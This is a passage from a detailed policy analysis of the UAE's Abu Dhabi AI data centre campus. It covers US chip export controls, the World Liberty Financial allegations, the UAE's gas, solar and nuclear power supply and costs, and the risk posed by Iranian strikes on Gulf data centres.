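Single data centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are small enough to smuggle, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year and smugglers took 1%, they would have 5,000. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, dismissed the fear of smuggling in May 2025, saying that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a "trust but verify" agreement would be enough (The National, 2025). He has a point about complete racks, which weigh more than a tonne.

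The UAE's position as a trading hub makes the checks harder. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, links the country to evasion of sanctions and export controls. BIS acknowledges in its notice that illicit buyers could exploit the UAE's transport network, but also calls the country a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods.

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, because a Chinese developer could train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi without moving any of them. Washington had restricted such remote access through conditions in its export licences. Leber and colleagues argue that those restrictions therefore disappeared for buyers that no longer need a licence. G42 may still turn Chinese customers away, but that now depends more on its own policy and less on terms that BIS can enforce.

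A thief could also steal a model rather than the chips. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copied it could run the model without paying to train it. Brookings counts foreign spies and dishonest employees among the threats. It adds that a data centre abroad is subject to local law, which may let the host government demand data, and that a country that hosts much of America's computing capacity could use it as leverage in a dispute.

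Brookings recommends deciding which kinds of work to allow in which countries, and does not conclude that such data centres should stay in the United States. Answering users' questions works better close to those users, but training can happen almost anywhere. By that logic, American companies could serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and train their best models at home. The models' weights could still be stolen, because a data centre needs a copy of them to answer questions.

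The study is the first in a series and doesn't estimate how likely any of these threats are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded it. Google is on the approved list, but the study's warnings don't obviously serve the company's interest in building abroad.

### The case for selling

Sacks's main argument for selling chips to the UAE is that it helps get the rest of the world to use American technology. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he called the decision to sell a turning point in making American technology a "dominant standard". Programmers write software for the chips they have, so a country that starts with Nvidia is likely to stay with it. If Washington refuses to sell, Huawei gets a chance to win the same customers.

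Events after 2023 partly support him. Once the US restricted sales, Chinese companies offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. But G42 responded to the restrictions by removing Chinese hardware, which suggests that withholding chips can also bring a buyer closer to the US.

The Middle East Institute also argues that America can only stay ahead of China by adding computing capacity abroad as well as at home. Slow grid connections and local opposition hinder new American data centres, as Brookings also notes. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the sales as a gamble that the extra revenue and innovation will outweigh the risk of technology reaching US adversaries, and says it is unclear whether Trump's approach or Biden's is right.

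These arguments are strongest when American companies operate the chips, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised in May 2025 would happen at the Abu Dhabi campus. Since July 2026 G42 has been able to buy chips for itself without a licence, which goes further than the policy Lutnick defended. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments in return for this exemption. G42's conversion into a US company would be the biggest concession, but the exemption started before the conversion happened.

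### The World Liberty Financial allegation

Critics of the policy suspect that the Trump family's financial interests also motivated it. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it (Weiss, 2026, *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*). The two men who signed for Tahnoon's side also held senior posts at G42.

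The buyer paid half the money upfront. Of that, $187 million went to entities controlled by the Trump family and at least $31 million to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to the Journal, as cited in The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board, according to the Senate Democrats.

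MGX brought the company more business in 2025 when it bought a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. USD1 is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin issuer holds dollars or similar assets against its tokens and can keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate report quotes.

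The Senate Democrats list ten decisions after the investment that helped the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule, the May 2025 framework and the November chip approval. They conclude that these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Their evidence is the timing, the money and the people who worked on both sides, and it includes no document or witness connecting the payment to a decision on chips.

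World Liberty told Weiss that any such connection was "100% false". Its spokesman told CNN that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the transaction. Trump said he didn't know about the investment. The White House also denied a link to the chip approvals, and its counsel said the president took no part in business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A White House spokeswoman said there was no conflict because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The trust keeps Trump from running the company, but it doesn't by itself stop him from benefiting from the company's profits.

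Several facts fit an ordinary policy explanation. Biden's officials had already approved chips for G42, the Diffusion Rule ended for every country, and Humain and G42 each received 35,000 chips. Washington also reportedly left G42 out of a first round of approvals in October 2025, months after the investment. If the investment had bought the policy, G42 would probably have received approval sooner.

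The July 2026 promise about MGX is harder to explain as general policy, since BIS favoured one investment company and gave no reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told Good Morning America that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, but "we've got no way to know that". IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the deal was still drawing scrutiny in late November 2026.

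The suspicion that Abu Dhabi bought its access to AI chips is a risk for the UAE even if it is wrong, because a later president who believed it would have a political reason to take that access away.

### What a later US government could withdraw

A new administration could quickly tighten controls on chip exports to the UAE. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, which US law doesn't require for such export rules, and could cancel it the same way. In G42's case, Washington would only have to let the approval expire. BIS could also remove American companies from the list, review MGX's applications less favourably or restore the old conditions on remote access. Its controls also cover related software and technical information, so it could make existing chips harder to maintain. Those chips would keep working, but G42's data centres would fall behind without new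 ones.

The UAE could retaliate if Washington cut off its chip supply. Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips already in the region, according to an earlier article in Just Security. Seizing them would work only once, since no American company would send more. American tenants would protect the UAE better. If OpenAI and Microsoft served millions of customers from Abu Dhabi, a president who cut off the supply would also hurt those companies.

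Chinese chips are a poor substitute for American ones for now. Engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and the American tenants for whom G42 is building the campus would be unlikely to use Huawei hardware. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules, even outside the United States. If G42 installed a few racks of Chinese chips, it might therefore lose access to far more racks of American ones. Chinese suppliers would become a serious option mainly if Washington had already cut off the UAE's supply, and G42 would then have to rebuild the links it broke in 2024.

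If Washington or OpenAI withdrew the GPT models, ADNOC could move its agents to an open model running on the chips G42 already had. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download the models and run them without further permission from the developer. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has released its own open models, called Falcon, since 2023. ADNOC would have to test its agents again and might get worse results. New chips would still need Washington's permission.

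## Whether cheap and plentiful energy gives the UAE an advantage

The UAE needs US approval for its chips but decides how to use its own gas and sunshine. On 20 May 2026 Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive, told the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, that "the AI race is an electron race". He added that countries with "reliable, scalable, and affordable power" would have a major advantage, according to The Circuit's *UAE boosting use of AI in physical world*. ADNOC sells gas, so he has an obvious interest in making this argument.

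Besides cheap power, a country needs to offer data centre operators a quick connection, a supply that almost never fails and enough spare capacity to expand.

The UAE's most impressive price comes from the two-gigawatt Al Dhafra solar plant, which opened in 2023 and sells power at 1.32 cents a kilowatt-hour. American industrial customers paid a little over eight cents on average in 2024. But this comparison overstates the UAE's advantage, because the American price includes delivery and power at night, and Al Dhafra's does not.

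Abu Dhabi should be able to connect a data centre quickly because the state controls each step. The state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) forecasts demand and signs the contracts for new plants, and other state-controlled companies build the lines. A developer in the United States may have to satisfy a utility, a regional grid operator, a state regulator and a town council, any of which can delay the project.

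The UAE's grid is also reliable, at least in peacetime. Dubai's utility reported about one minute of lost supply per customer in 2024, while the average American customer loses power for hours each year. But most American outages happen in local cables, which large data centres bypass by connecting directly to high-voltage lines, so the UAE's advantage for AI is smaller than these averages suggest. The Iran war also added the risk of attacks on energy sites.

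Spare generating capacity depends on the season. Electricity demand peaks on summer afternoons because of air conditioning and falls to about half that level in winter, which leaves many gas plants idle. A data centre runs all year and needs the most cooling on those same summer afternoons. It could use power from the idle plants for much of the year, but the grid would still need new plants to meet the summer peak. G42 could reduce that need by agreeing to postpone less urgent work, such as training, for a few hours on the hottest days.

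### Gas, nuclear and solar power

Gas plants generate about two-thirds of the UAE's electricity. The most efficient kind, called combined-cycle, burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. Barakah, a nuclear station on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city, generates about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of the rest is solar.

Masdar and EWEC are building a solar and battery plant that should deliver one gigawatt day and night. It needs 5.2 gigawatts of panels because panels reach full power for only a few hours around midday. The batteries will store 19 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply one gigawatt for 19 hours, which is longer than any night. Several dusty days in a row would be harder to cover, and gas plants would probably have to help.

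| Plant | Output | In service | Cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujairah F3 (gas) | 2.4 GW | 2023 | About $1.1 billion, without fuel | $0.5 billion |
| Barakah (nuclear) | 5.6 GW | 2021 to 2024 | $24.4 billion (2016 financing) | $4.4 billion |
| Masdar and EWEC (solar and batteries) | 1 GW, continuous | Due in 2027 | About $6 billion | $6 billion |

The solar and battery plant costs the most per gigawatt, but it needs no fuel. If its owners repaid the $6 billion over 25 years at 7% interest, each kilowatt-hour would cost about 5.9 cents before maintenance. That is more than four times Al Dhafra's price and a better guide to what a data centre would pay for solar power around the clock.

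The Fujairah F3 gas plant took about three years to build, while Barakah's four nuclear reactors took twelve, so gas is the obvious choice for a campus that wants to grow before 2030. But the UAE buys its large turbines from the same few manufacturers as everyone else, and they have long waiting lists. Its neighbours are ordering turbines too. In 2025 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy $14.2 billion of gas turbines and other energy products from the American manufacturer GE Vernova, according to Latitude Media's *The Middle East is embracing AI*.

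When the US and UAE governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, they said it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Homes and businesses already use everything the Barakah nuclear plant produces. If the campus took some of that output, gas plants would have to burn more fuel to supply everyone else.

### How much electricity the campus would use

A five-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 43.8 terawatt-hours. Data centres seldom run at their limit, and at a more realistic 80% load the campus would use 35 terawatt-hours. That would add about 21% to the UAE's annual demand of about 170 terawatt-hours, and is almost as much as Barakah produces.

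The total is higher if the five gigawatts covers only the computers. At Khazna's usual ratio of 1.5 watts in total for every watt the computers use, the campus would use 52.6 terawatt-hours a year, or 31% of present demand.

The early stages of the campus are much easier to supply. At the same 80% load, the first 200 megawatts would use 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what the country uses now, and the first gigawatt would use 7 terawatt-hours, or 4%. Many countries could supply that much power, so the UAE's energy would become a real advantage only if the campus grew well beyond its first gigawatt.

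### What the gas from Ruwais Diyab could power

On the day it signed with OpenAI, ADNOC approved Ruwais Diyab, its first large project to extract gas from rock that doesn't release it easily. Enerdata's *ADNOC reaches FID on 3.6 bcm/year Ruwais Diyab gas project* (2026), which cites ADNOC's press release from that day, gives an initial target of 345 million cubic feet of raw gas a day, starting in 2029.

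A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of heat, so Ruwais Diyab's daily output would contain about 103.5 gigawatt-hours, an average of 4.3 gigawatts over 24 hours. A combined-cycle plant turns 55% to 60% of the heat into electricity, which gives 2.4 to 2.6 gigawatts. Ruwais Diyab could therefore fuel one plant the size of Fujairah F3, or meet about half of the campus's demand at full power.

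This is an upper limit because the 345 million cubic feet is raw gas, and processing removes impurities and valuable liquids before the rest reaches a power station. The loss can be large. Wood Mackenzie's *An ADNOC trilogy (part 3)* describes an ADNOC field where nearly a quarter of the gas is hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrodes metal. A plant there can turn 1.45 billion cubic feet of raw gas a day into about 740 million cubic feet for sale. The same proportion at Ruwais Diyab would cut the power to about 1.3 gigawatts. However, the two fields have very different rock, and few gas fields contain that much hydrogen sulphide.

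This gas will go into the UAE's general gas network, and ADNOC has not reserved it for data centres. It should support industry and exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) for more than 25 years, according to Sengupta's *ADNOC reaches FID for Ruwais Diyab development*. Production could later rise to a billion cubic feet a day, which by the same calculation would be enough for about 7 gigawatts, more than the whole campus needs.

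Sengupta puts the UAE's conventional gas reserves at 298 trillion cubic feet, with another 160 trillion in rock like that at Ruwais Diyab. At 80% load, the campus would need about 550 million cubic feet a day, or 0.2 trillion a year. At that rate, the conventional reserves alone could supply it for more than a thousand years.

Production is the tighter limit. The UAE still imports close to two billion cubic feet of gas a day from Qatar by pipeline, under a contract that runs until 2032. In January, ADNOC (2026) approved an offshore gas project that it described as "supporting UAE gas self-sufficiency", which the country had not yet reached. A larger offshore project, Umm Shaif, will cost $6.2 billion and should produce more than 600 million cubic feet a day by 2030. Dayanand, in *ADNOC approves $6.2 billion Umm Shaif gas development*, puts this at almost 10% of the UAE's gas use. The campus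 would use nearly all of that output. ADNOC should also get more gas from its oil wells now that the UAE has left OPEC and can pump more oil.

### Grid delays and local opposition in America

The campus is more attractive to American companies because building at home has become harder. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* points out that a developer can often finish a data centre well before the power stations and lines it needs are ready. It cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data centres worldwide.

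Transformers are another bottleneck. Large ones convert electricity from the high voltage of long-distance lines to the lower voltage that a site can use, and factories build them to order. Imports met 71% of American demand for them in 2023. AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment, meant to reduce dependence on imports, could lengthen the wait for transformers.

Many Americans also don't want a data centre near them. In a Gallup poll that AGSI cites, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their local area. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in the four months before its survey of June and July 2026. Most Republicans and most Democrats opposed new sites, though Republicans were less hostile.

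Communities that block local permits have become a bottleneck for data centre construction, according to *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). In the November midterm elections, voters in various states approved 40 of 41 measures to ban or restrict data centres, according to *Trump threatens to penalise tech companies that build data centres* (MercoPress, 2026), which cites El País for the count.

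Still, someone who opposes a data centre nearby may accept one in the next state, and developers need only enough willing communities. OpenAI's ten gigawatts of American contracts suggest that they can find enough. Technology companies are offering towns more money and asking for fewer tax breaks. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). New lines would take years to build, so the UAE probably has until around 2030 to benefit from the American shortage.

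### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

President Trump wants American companies to build data centres at home despite this opposition. In August he told Americans to embrace data centres or end up "backwards and poor", according to The National's *'Let data reign'* (2026). On 20 November he said at the White House, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," then added that they could do it but would face "a tremendous tax".

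According to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, Trump argued that China would otherwise "take all of them" and singled out a proposed data centre in Finland. He gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would pay. He also said he had not yet told his officials. The threat was therefore a statement of intent, and it did not mention the UAE.

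A tax would be hard to pass because Congress sets taxes under the US Constitution, and Democrats will control it from January 2027. MercoPress expects them and the affected companies to resist. Trump could do more damage to the campus through export controls, because the Commerce Department can stop chip shipments without a vote. The department was already tightening its policy, and the week before Trump spoke it announced measures to stop China from using advanced Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

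The effect on Abu Dhabi would depend on whether the tax applied to building a data centre or to using one. OpenAI could argue that it is only a tenant on the campus. Microsoft would be more exposed because it is investing its own money in the UAE. A tax on all foreign computing would hit both companies and every other American cloud company that serves customers in Europe or Asia, which is a strong reason to expect exemptions.

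MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treats Trump's tax threat as a policy risk to $153 billion of planned Gulf projects. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertain American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. That could be true of companies selling to local customers, who would have fewer American services to choose from. But the argument applies poorly to the campus, whose main tenants are supposed to be American.

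### What cheap electricity is worth

Chips cost an AI data centre far more than electricity does. A one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi would use 10.5 terawatt-hours a year at 80% load and Khazna's usual ratio of total to computing electricity. If three-quarters of Epoch AI's $37.9 billion cost estimate for the cluster is for chips and other computer equipment that last five years, and the rest is for buildings that last twenty, the cluster would cost about $6.2 billion a year before electricity, interest and staff.

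| Electricity price (cents per kilowatt-hour) | Yearly bill | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $420 million | 6% |
| 6 | $631 million | 9% |
| 8 | $841 million | 12% |
| 12 | $1,261 million | 17% |

If Abu Dhabi charged four cents per kilowatt-hour and a rival site charged eight, the operator would save $420 million a year. A 7% discount on the computer equipment would save about as much. Cheap power could not attract AI companies to a country that had trouble getting chips.

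Getting power sooner is worth more to an operator than getting it cheaply. The equipment loses about $474 million in value each month, so waiting one month for a grid connection would cost more than cheap electricity saves in a year. An operator could avoid that loss by ordering its chips later, but it would still lose a month of revenue. American AI companies might therefore accept expensive power in Abu Dhabi if they could have it two years sooner.

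Al Jaber's argument is therefore stronger on speed than on price, but the UAE hasn't yet proved that it is faster. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was partly running months before the Abu Dhabi campus had any working capacity. Texas is one of the quickest American states to build in, so the UAE may well be faster than Virginia or California. The next 800 megawatts will be the real test, because the grid will have to supply five times as much power in total.

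### Cooling and water in the desert

The UAE's hot climate reduces the savings from cheap power. Khazna's ratio of 1.5 is good for the region, but Google reports about 1.1 across its data centres. A gigawatt of computing at Google's ratio would use 7.7 terawatt-hours a year and cost $617 million at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. Power for the same computing in Abu Dhabi would cost $420 million at four cents. The saving falls by more than half, to about $200 million, because the Abu Dhabi site needs more power for cooling and other equipment.

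Khazna is addressing the heat by using liquid, which carries it away much better than air. Its strategy chief told Arab News that the company was investing in direct liquid cooling, which normally pumps coolant through plates attached to the chips, and in immersion cooling, which submerges whole servers in fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid can cool the servers even when it is fairly warm, so the site needs less refrigeration. The ratio of 1.5 dates from 2025, and a campus designed for liquid cooling should do better, although outside air at 45°C will always absorb less heat than air at 15°C.

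Evaporating water is a cheap way to cool a data centre, but the UAE has very little fresh water. If the full campus evaporated one litre per kilowatt-hour, it would need 35 billion litres a year, or about 96,000 cubic metres a day. That is more than a tenth of what Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant, one of the world's largest desalination plants, can produce (about 900,000 cubic metres a day).

Removing salt from that much seawater would take about 0.12 terawatt-hours a year, less than half a percent of the electricity the campus would use. The UAE can therefore supply the water, provided it builds the plants and pipes. Khazna says it relies heavily on recycled water, which would leave more drinking water for homes. Khazna could also keep the coolant in a closed loop and use fans instead of evaporation, which would save most of the water but use more electricity on hot days.

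### Emissions

An efficient gas plant releases about 0.32 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If gas supplied the whole campus, the plants would emit about 11 million tonnes a year, roughly 5% of what the UAE emits now. Any methane that leaked from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

Latitude Media criticised the Gulf states in 2025 for tying AI to gas and nearly ignoring clean energy, which made up only about 15% of energy investment in the Middle East. It quoted Al Jaber, who had welcomed data centres' demand for gas as a return to "energy realism".

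The UAE is also building cleaner power. The Masdar plant would cover a quarter of the campus's average demand, and four such plants would cover all of it for about $24 billion. Five gigawatts of data centres would cost far more, at $190 billion based on Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt. The UAE could therefore afford to run the campus mostly on solar power, but so far it has committed to only one such plant.

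ADNOC also captures carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Its Habshan project, which JPT reported was due for completion in 2026, would store 1.5 million tonnes a year and raise the company's total capacity to 2.3 million. Even if ADNOC used its total capacity for the campus, it would offset only a fifth of the emissions from gas.

A fairer objection to the criticism is that the chips would use power wherever they were. Many new American data centres also run on gas, so moving one from Texas to Abu Dhabi may change world emissions very little. The move would help the climate only if the UAE site's power were cleaner than the American site's by enough to make up for the extra cooling.

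### Gas that could be exported

ADNOC cannot export gas that power stations burn. It is building an LNG plant at Ruwais that will more than double the company's LNG production capacity, to about 15 million tonnes a year. Producing the plant's 9.6 million tonnes would require about 1.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than three times the first output of Ruwais Diyab. ADNOC plans to run the plant on clean power, so it would also compete with data centres for low-carbon electricity. In July, ADNOC (2026) announced a target of 47 million tonnes of LNG capacity to market by 2035, which probably includes gas produced in other countries.

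Power stations get cheap gas only if ADNOC accepts less than it could earn abroad. Traders usually price gas per million British thermal units (mmBtu), and a modern plant burns about six mmBtu to generate a megawatt-hour. Suppose ADNOC could earn $6 per mmBtu from exports, after paying to liquefy and ship the gas, but sold it to power stations for $2. A gigawatt of computing would use about 63 million mmBtu a year, so ADNOC would give up about $250 million a year.

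This is only about 4% of the yearly cost of that computing. If the data centre is profitable, burning the gas at home could easily earn the UAE more than exporting it, and the work would also train local engineers. The gas is a much safer investment than the chips because, if the tenants leave, ADNOC can send it to an LNG plant, provided the plant has room.

Whether the UAE gains also depends on who receives the $250 million. If G42 pays a low price for power and passes the saving on through lower rent, much of the benefit goes to OpenAI and other American tenants. The UAE would then be using its gas to subsidise the companies it hopes to earn money from. To profit from its energy, it would have to charge tenants more for a quick connection than the power costs to supply, and it can do that only while they have trouble getting power at home.

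## The Iran war and the physical risk to Gulf data centres

Tenants will pay extra for a quick connection in Abu Dhabi only if they trust the site to keep running. In 2026, Iran showed that it could disable data centres in the Gulf. The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at the UAE, Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

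The attacks also reached energy sites. On 3 April debris started a fire that stopped work at Abu Dhabi's Habshan gas facilities, and an incident at Ajban injured twelve people, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in wars. A ceasefire followed within a week, but President Trump declared it "over" in July. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reported that by 21 July American forces had bombed Iran for ten consecutive nights. Several Gulf states were soon exchanging strikes with Iran and its allies, and satellite images showed damage to at least one important Saudi oil facility, according to Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026).

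The United States and Iran exchanged strikes again around the start of September. In the autumn the Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, claimed deadly attacks on the Saudi capital, Riyadh. On 30 October Trump said the United States might carry out another military operation against Iran, Reuters reported. Khazna still finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus, it announced on 8 December.

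### The attacks on Amazon and Oracle sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has suffered most of the known damage. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, has claimed several attacks, but the evidence for them varies.

| Date in 2026 | Site | Evidence | Damage | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS data centres, UAE | AWS statement | Structural, fire and water damage | Two of three UAE zones offline |
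| 1 March | AWS data centre, Bahrain | AWS statement | Damage from a drone that landed nearby | One zone impaired |
| 1 April | Batelco headquarters in Hamala, Bahrain, which hosts AWS equipment | Press report and IRGC claim | Fire | Unclear |
| 2 April | Oracle building, Dubai | IRGC claim; Dubai confirmed only debris | Facade | Unclear |
| 18 and 21 July | Data centre in Askar, Bahrain, which hosts AWS equipment | IRGC claim, conflict monitor, satellite images | Visible from space | Unclear |
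| 24 July | AWS data centre in Zallaq, Bahrain | IRGC claim, conflict monitor, satellite images | Visible from space | Unclear |

The March strikes are the best documented because AWS described them itself, saying that two of its UAE sites had been "directly struck" (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* that the research firm Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

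AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that back each other up. This works well against ordinary accidents. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of failing in any week, two would fail in the same week about once in 65 years. But an attacker can target several zones on the same night, so the failures are no longer independent. Three of the UAE's biggest banks, the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem all had outages, according to Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

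Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that Iran had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and that a data centre is a large target. Afterwards the Iranian news agency Tasnim published an IRGC list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia.

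The April claims are less clear. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reported that missiles had set fire to the Hamala site of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator. The next day, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, probably referring to the same attack. It also said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Xinhua's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026) reported that the emirate's media office called this false. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reported that the office later acknowledged that debris from an interception had fallen on the facade of Oracle's building. Iran therefore seems to have overstated the damage, while Dubai's first denial did not mention any incident.

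In July the IRGC said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main site in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. AWS's public status page did not confirm the attack, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). The IRGC then released detailed satellite pictures of damage in Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg checked them against images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which supported the claim, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image covers about ten metres of ground, so the images can show a burned roof but not whether any servers underneath still work. The dates in the table are from ICT Business, which took them from the conflict monitor ACLED.

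On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already restarted elsewhere from copies, and attributes the loss to the March strikes. The later attacks probably contributed, since Christian counted only one impaired zone in Bahrain in April, but by September AWS was describing damage across several, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

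### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

In early April the IRGC released a video that showed satellite and night-vision footage of the Abu Dhabi campus under construction and threatened it with "complete and utter annihilation". According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the IRGC had not singled out the site by name before, and it tied the threat to American plans to attack civilian infrastructure in Iran.

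The threat was conditional, and Iran had not destroyed the buildings by December. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) nevertheless argues that the threat was more than rhetoric, because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centres. It adds that American and allied forces increasingly rely on AI infrastructure when making decisions, which gives Iran a military reason to attack it. A working campus full of expensive chips would also be a more tempting target than a building site.

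American tenants in the UAE's data centres make Washington less likely to cut off the supply of chips, but they also give Iran a reason to attack. So does the UAE's support for the American campaign, which helped it win easier access to chips in July.

The damage from a strike would depend on the campus's layout as well as its size. Destroying one of fifty buildings would remove 2% of the capacity, but a hit on a shared substation could stop many buildings at once, and large replacement transformers can take years to arrive. An attacker could also target the gas supply, as the shutdown at Habshan showed. Spreading the later gigawatts across the country, as officials have considered, would limit the loss from any single strike. Separate sites can handle work such as answering users' questions, but they are less suited to training a large model, which needs fast links between all its chips.

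### How an attack becomes a business cost

Lost service is the most direct cost. Amazon's worst-hit UAE zone had been down for 198 days when AWS gave up on recovering its data. An outage of that length across the campus's first 200 megawatts would cost about $2.2 billion in revenue, if each megawatt earned the $20 million a year that Together AI's Saudi project is supposed to earn. The owner would also have to replace the damaged equipment, and a single 100-megawatt building with its chips costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

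**Insurance.** Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so a data centre's owner has to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself. Insurers negotiate the price of this cover privately, but at an illustrative premium of 1% a year, the owner of a one-gigawatt cluster costing $37.9 billion would pay $379 million a year. That is nearly twice the $200 million a year the owner would save from cheap electricity, after the cost of extra cooling. At that premium, the insurer would break even, before its own expenses, if Iran destroyed one of the cluster's ten buildings every ten years.

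Lenders also charge higher interest when the risk is higher. If G42 borrowed 70% of the cost, each extra percentage point would add about $265 million a year to its interest payments.

Abu Dhabi could insure the campus itself and spare its tenants the premium. But a war that damaged the data centres could also block oil exports, so Abu Dhabi would likely have to cover the loss when its oil income had also fallen. Data centres in the UAE reduce the country's dependence on the oil price but not its exposure to Iran, while MGX's data centres in Texas and Wisconsin reduce both.

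**Air defence.** An interceptor for the American-made Patriot system costs about $4 million, while one of Iran's Shahed drones costs tens of thousands of dollars. Firing an interceptor to save a $3.8 billion building is still worth the money, but the stock is limited, and airports, desalination plants and homes need protection as well as data centres. A successful interception can also cause damage, as happened when debris fell on Oracle's building.

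Christian expects customers to keep copies of their systems in more than one region and to pay more as a result. Storing data abroad is fairly cheap, but keeping a second set of AI chips idle is expensive, and a customer that waits until an emergency to rent chips may find none available. Distance is a smaller problem. Frankfurt is about 5,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, which adds at least 50 milliseconds to each request and reply. A person chatting with an AI model would hardly notice the delay, but a payment system that exchanges many messages per purchase might slow down.

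Banks, hospitals and public bodies often have to keep their data inside the country. According to Christian, those customers could not legally comply when AWS told its customers to move out of the Middle East in March. ADNOC faces a similar problem because its agents are to run on G42's computing inside the UAE. It could keep a second working system at another Khazna site, which would protect it against one strike but not against a campaign like the one in March. An encrypted copy abroad would survive such a campaign, and ADNOC could keep the keys at home, but to run its agents there it would have to decrypt the data on foreign machines. It would have to decide whether to do this while a war was disrupting its wells, refineries and tankers, which is when a system for coordinating them would be most useful.

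People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the companies building the campus took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building. Al Eqtisadiah published the report in Arabic. More than 5,000 people were on the site in late 2025, so a one-day stoppage would lose more than 5,000 days of work. Specialists from abroad may also want higher pay or refuse to come, which would be most disruptive during commissioning and repairs.

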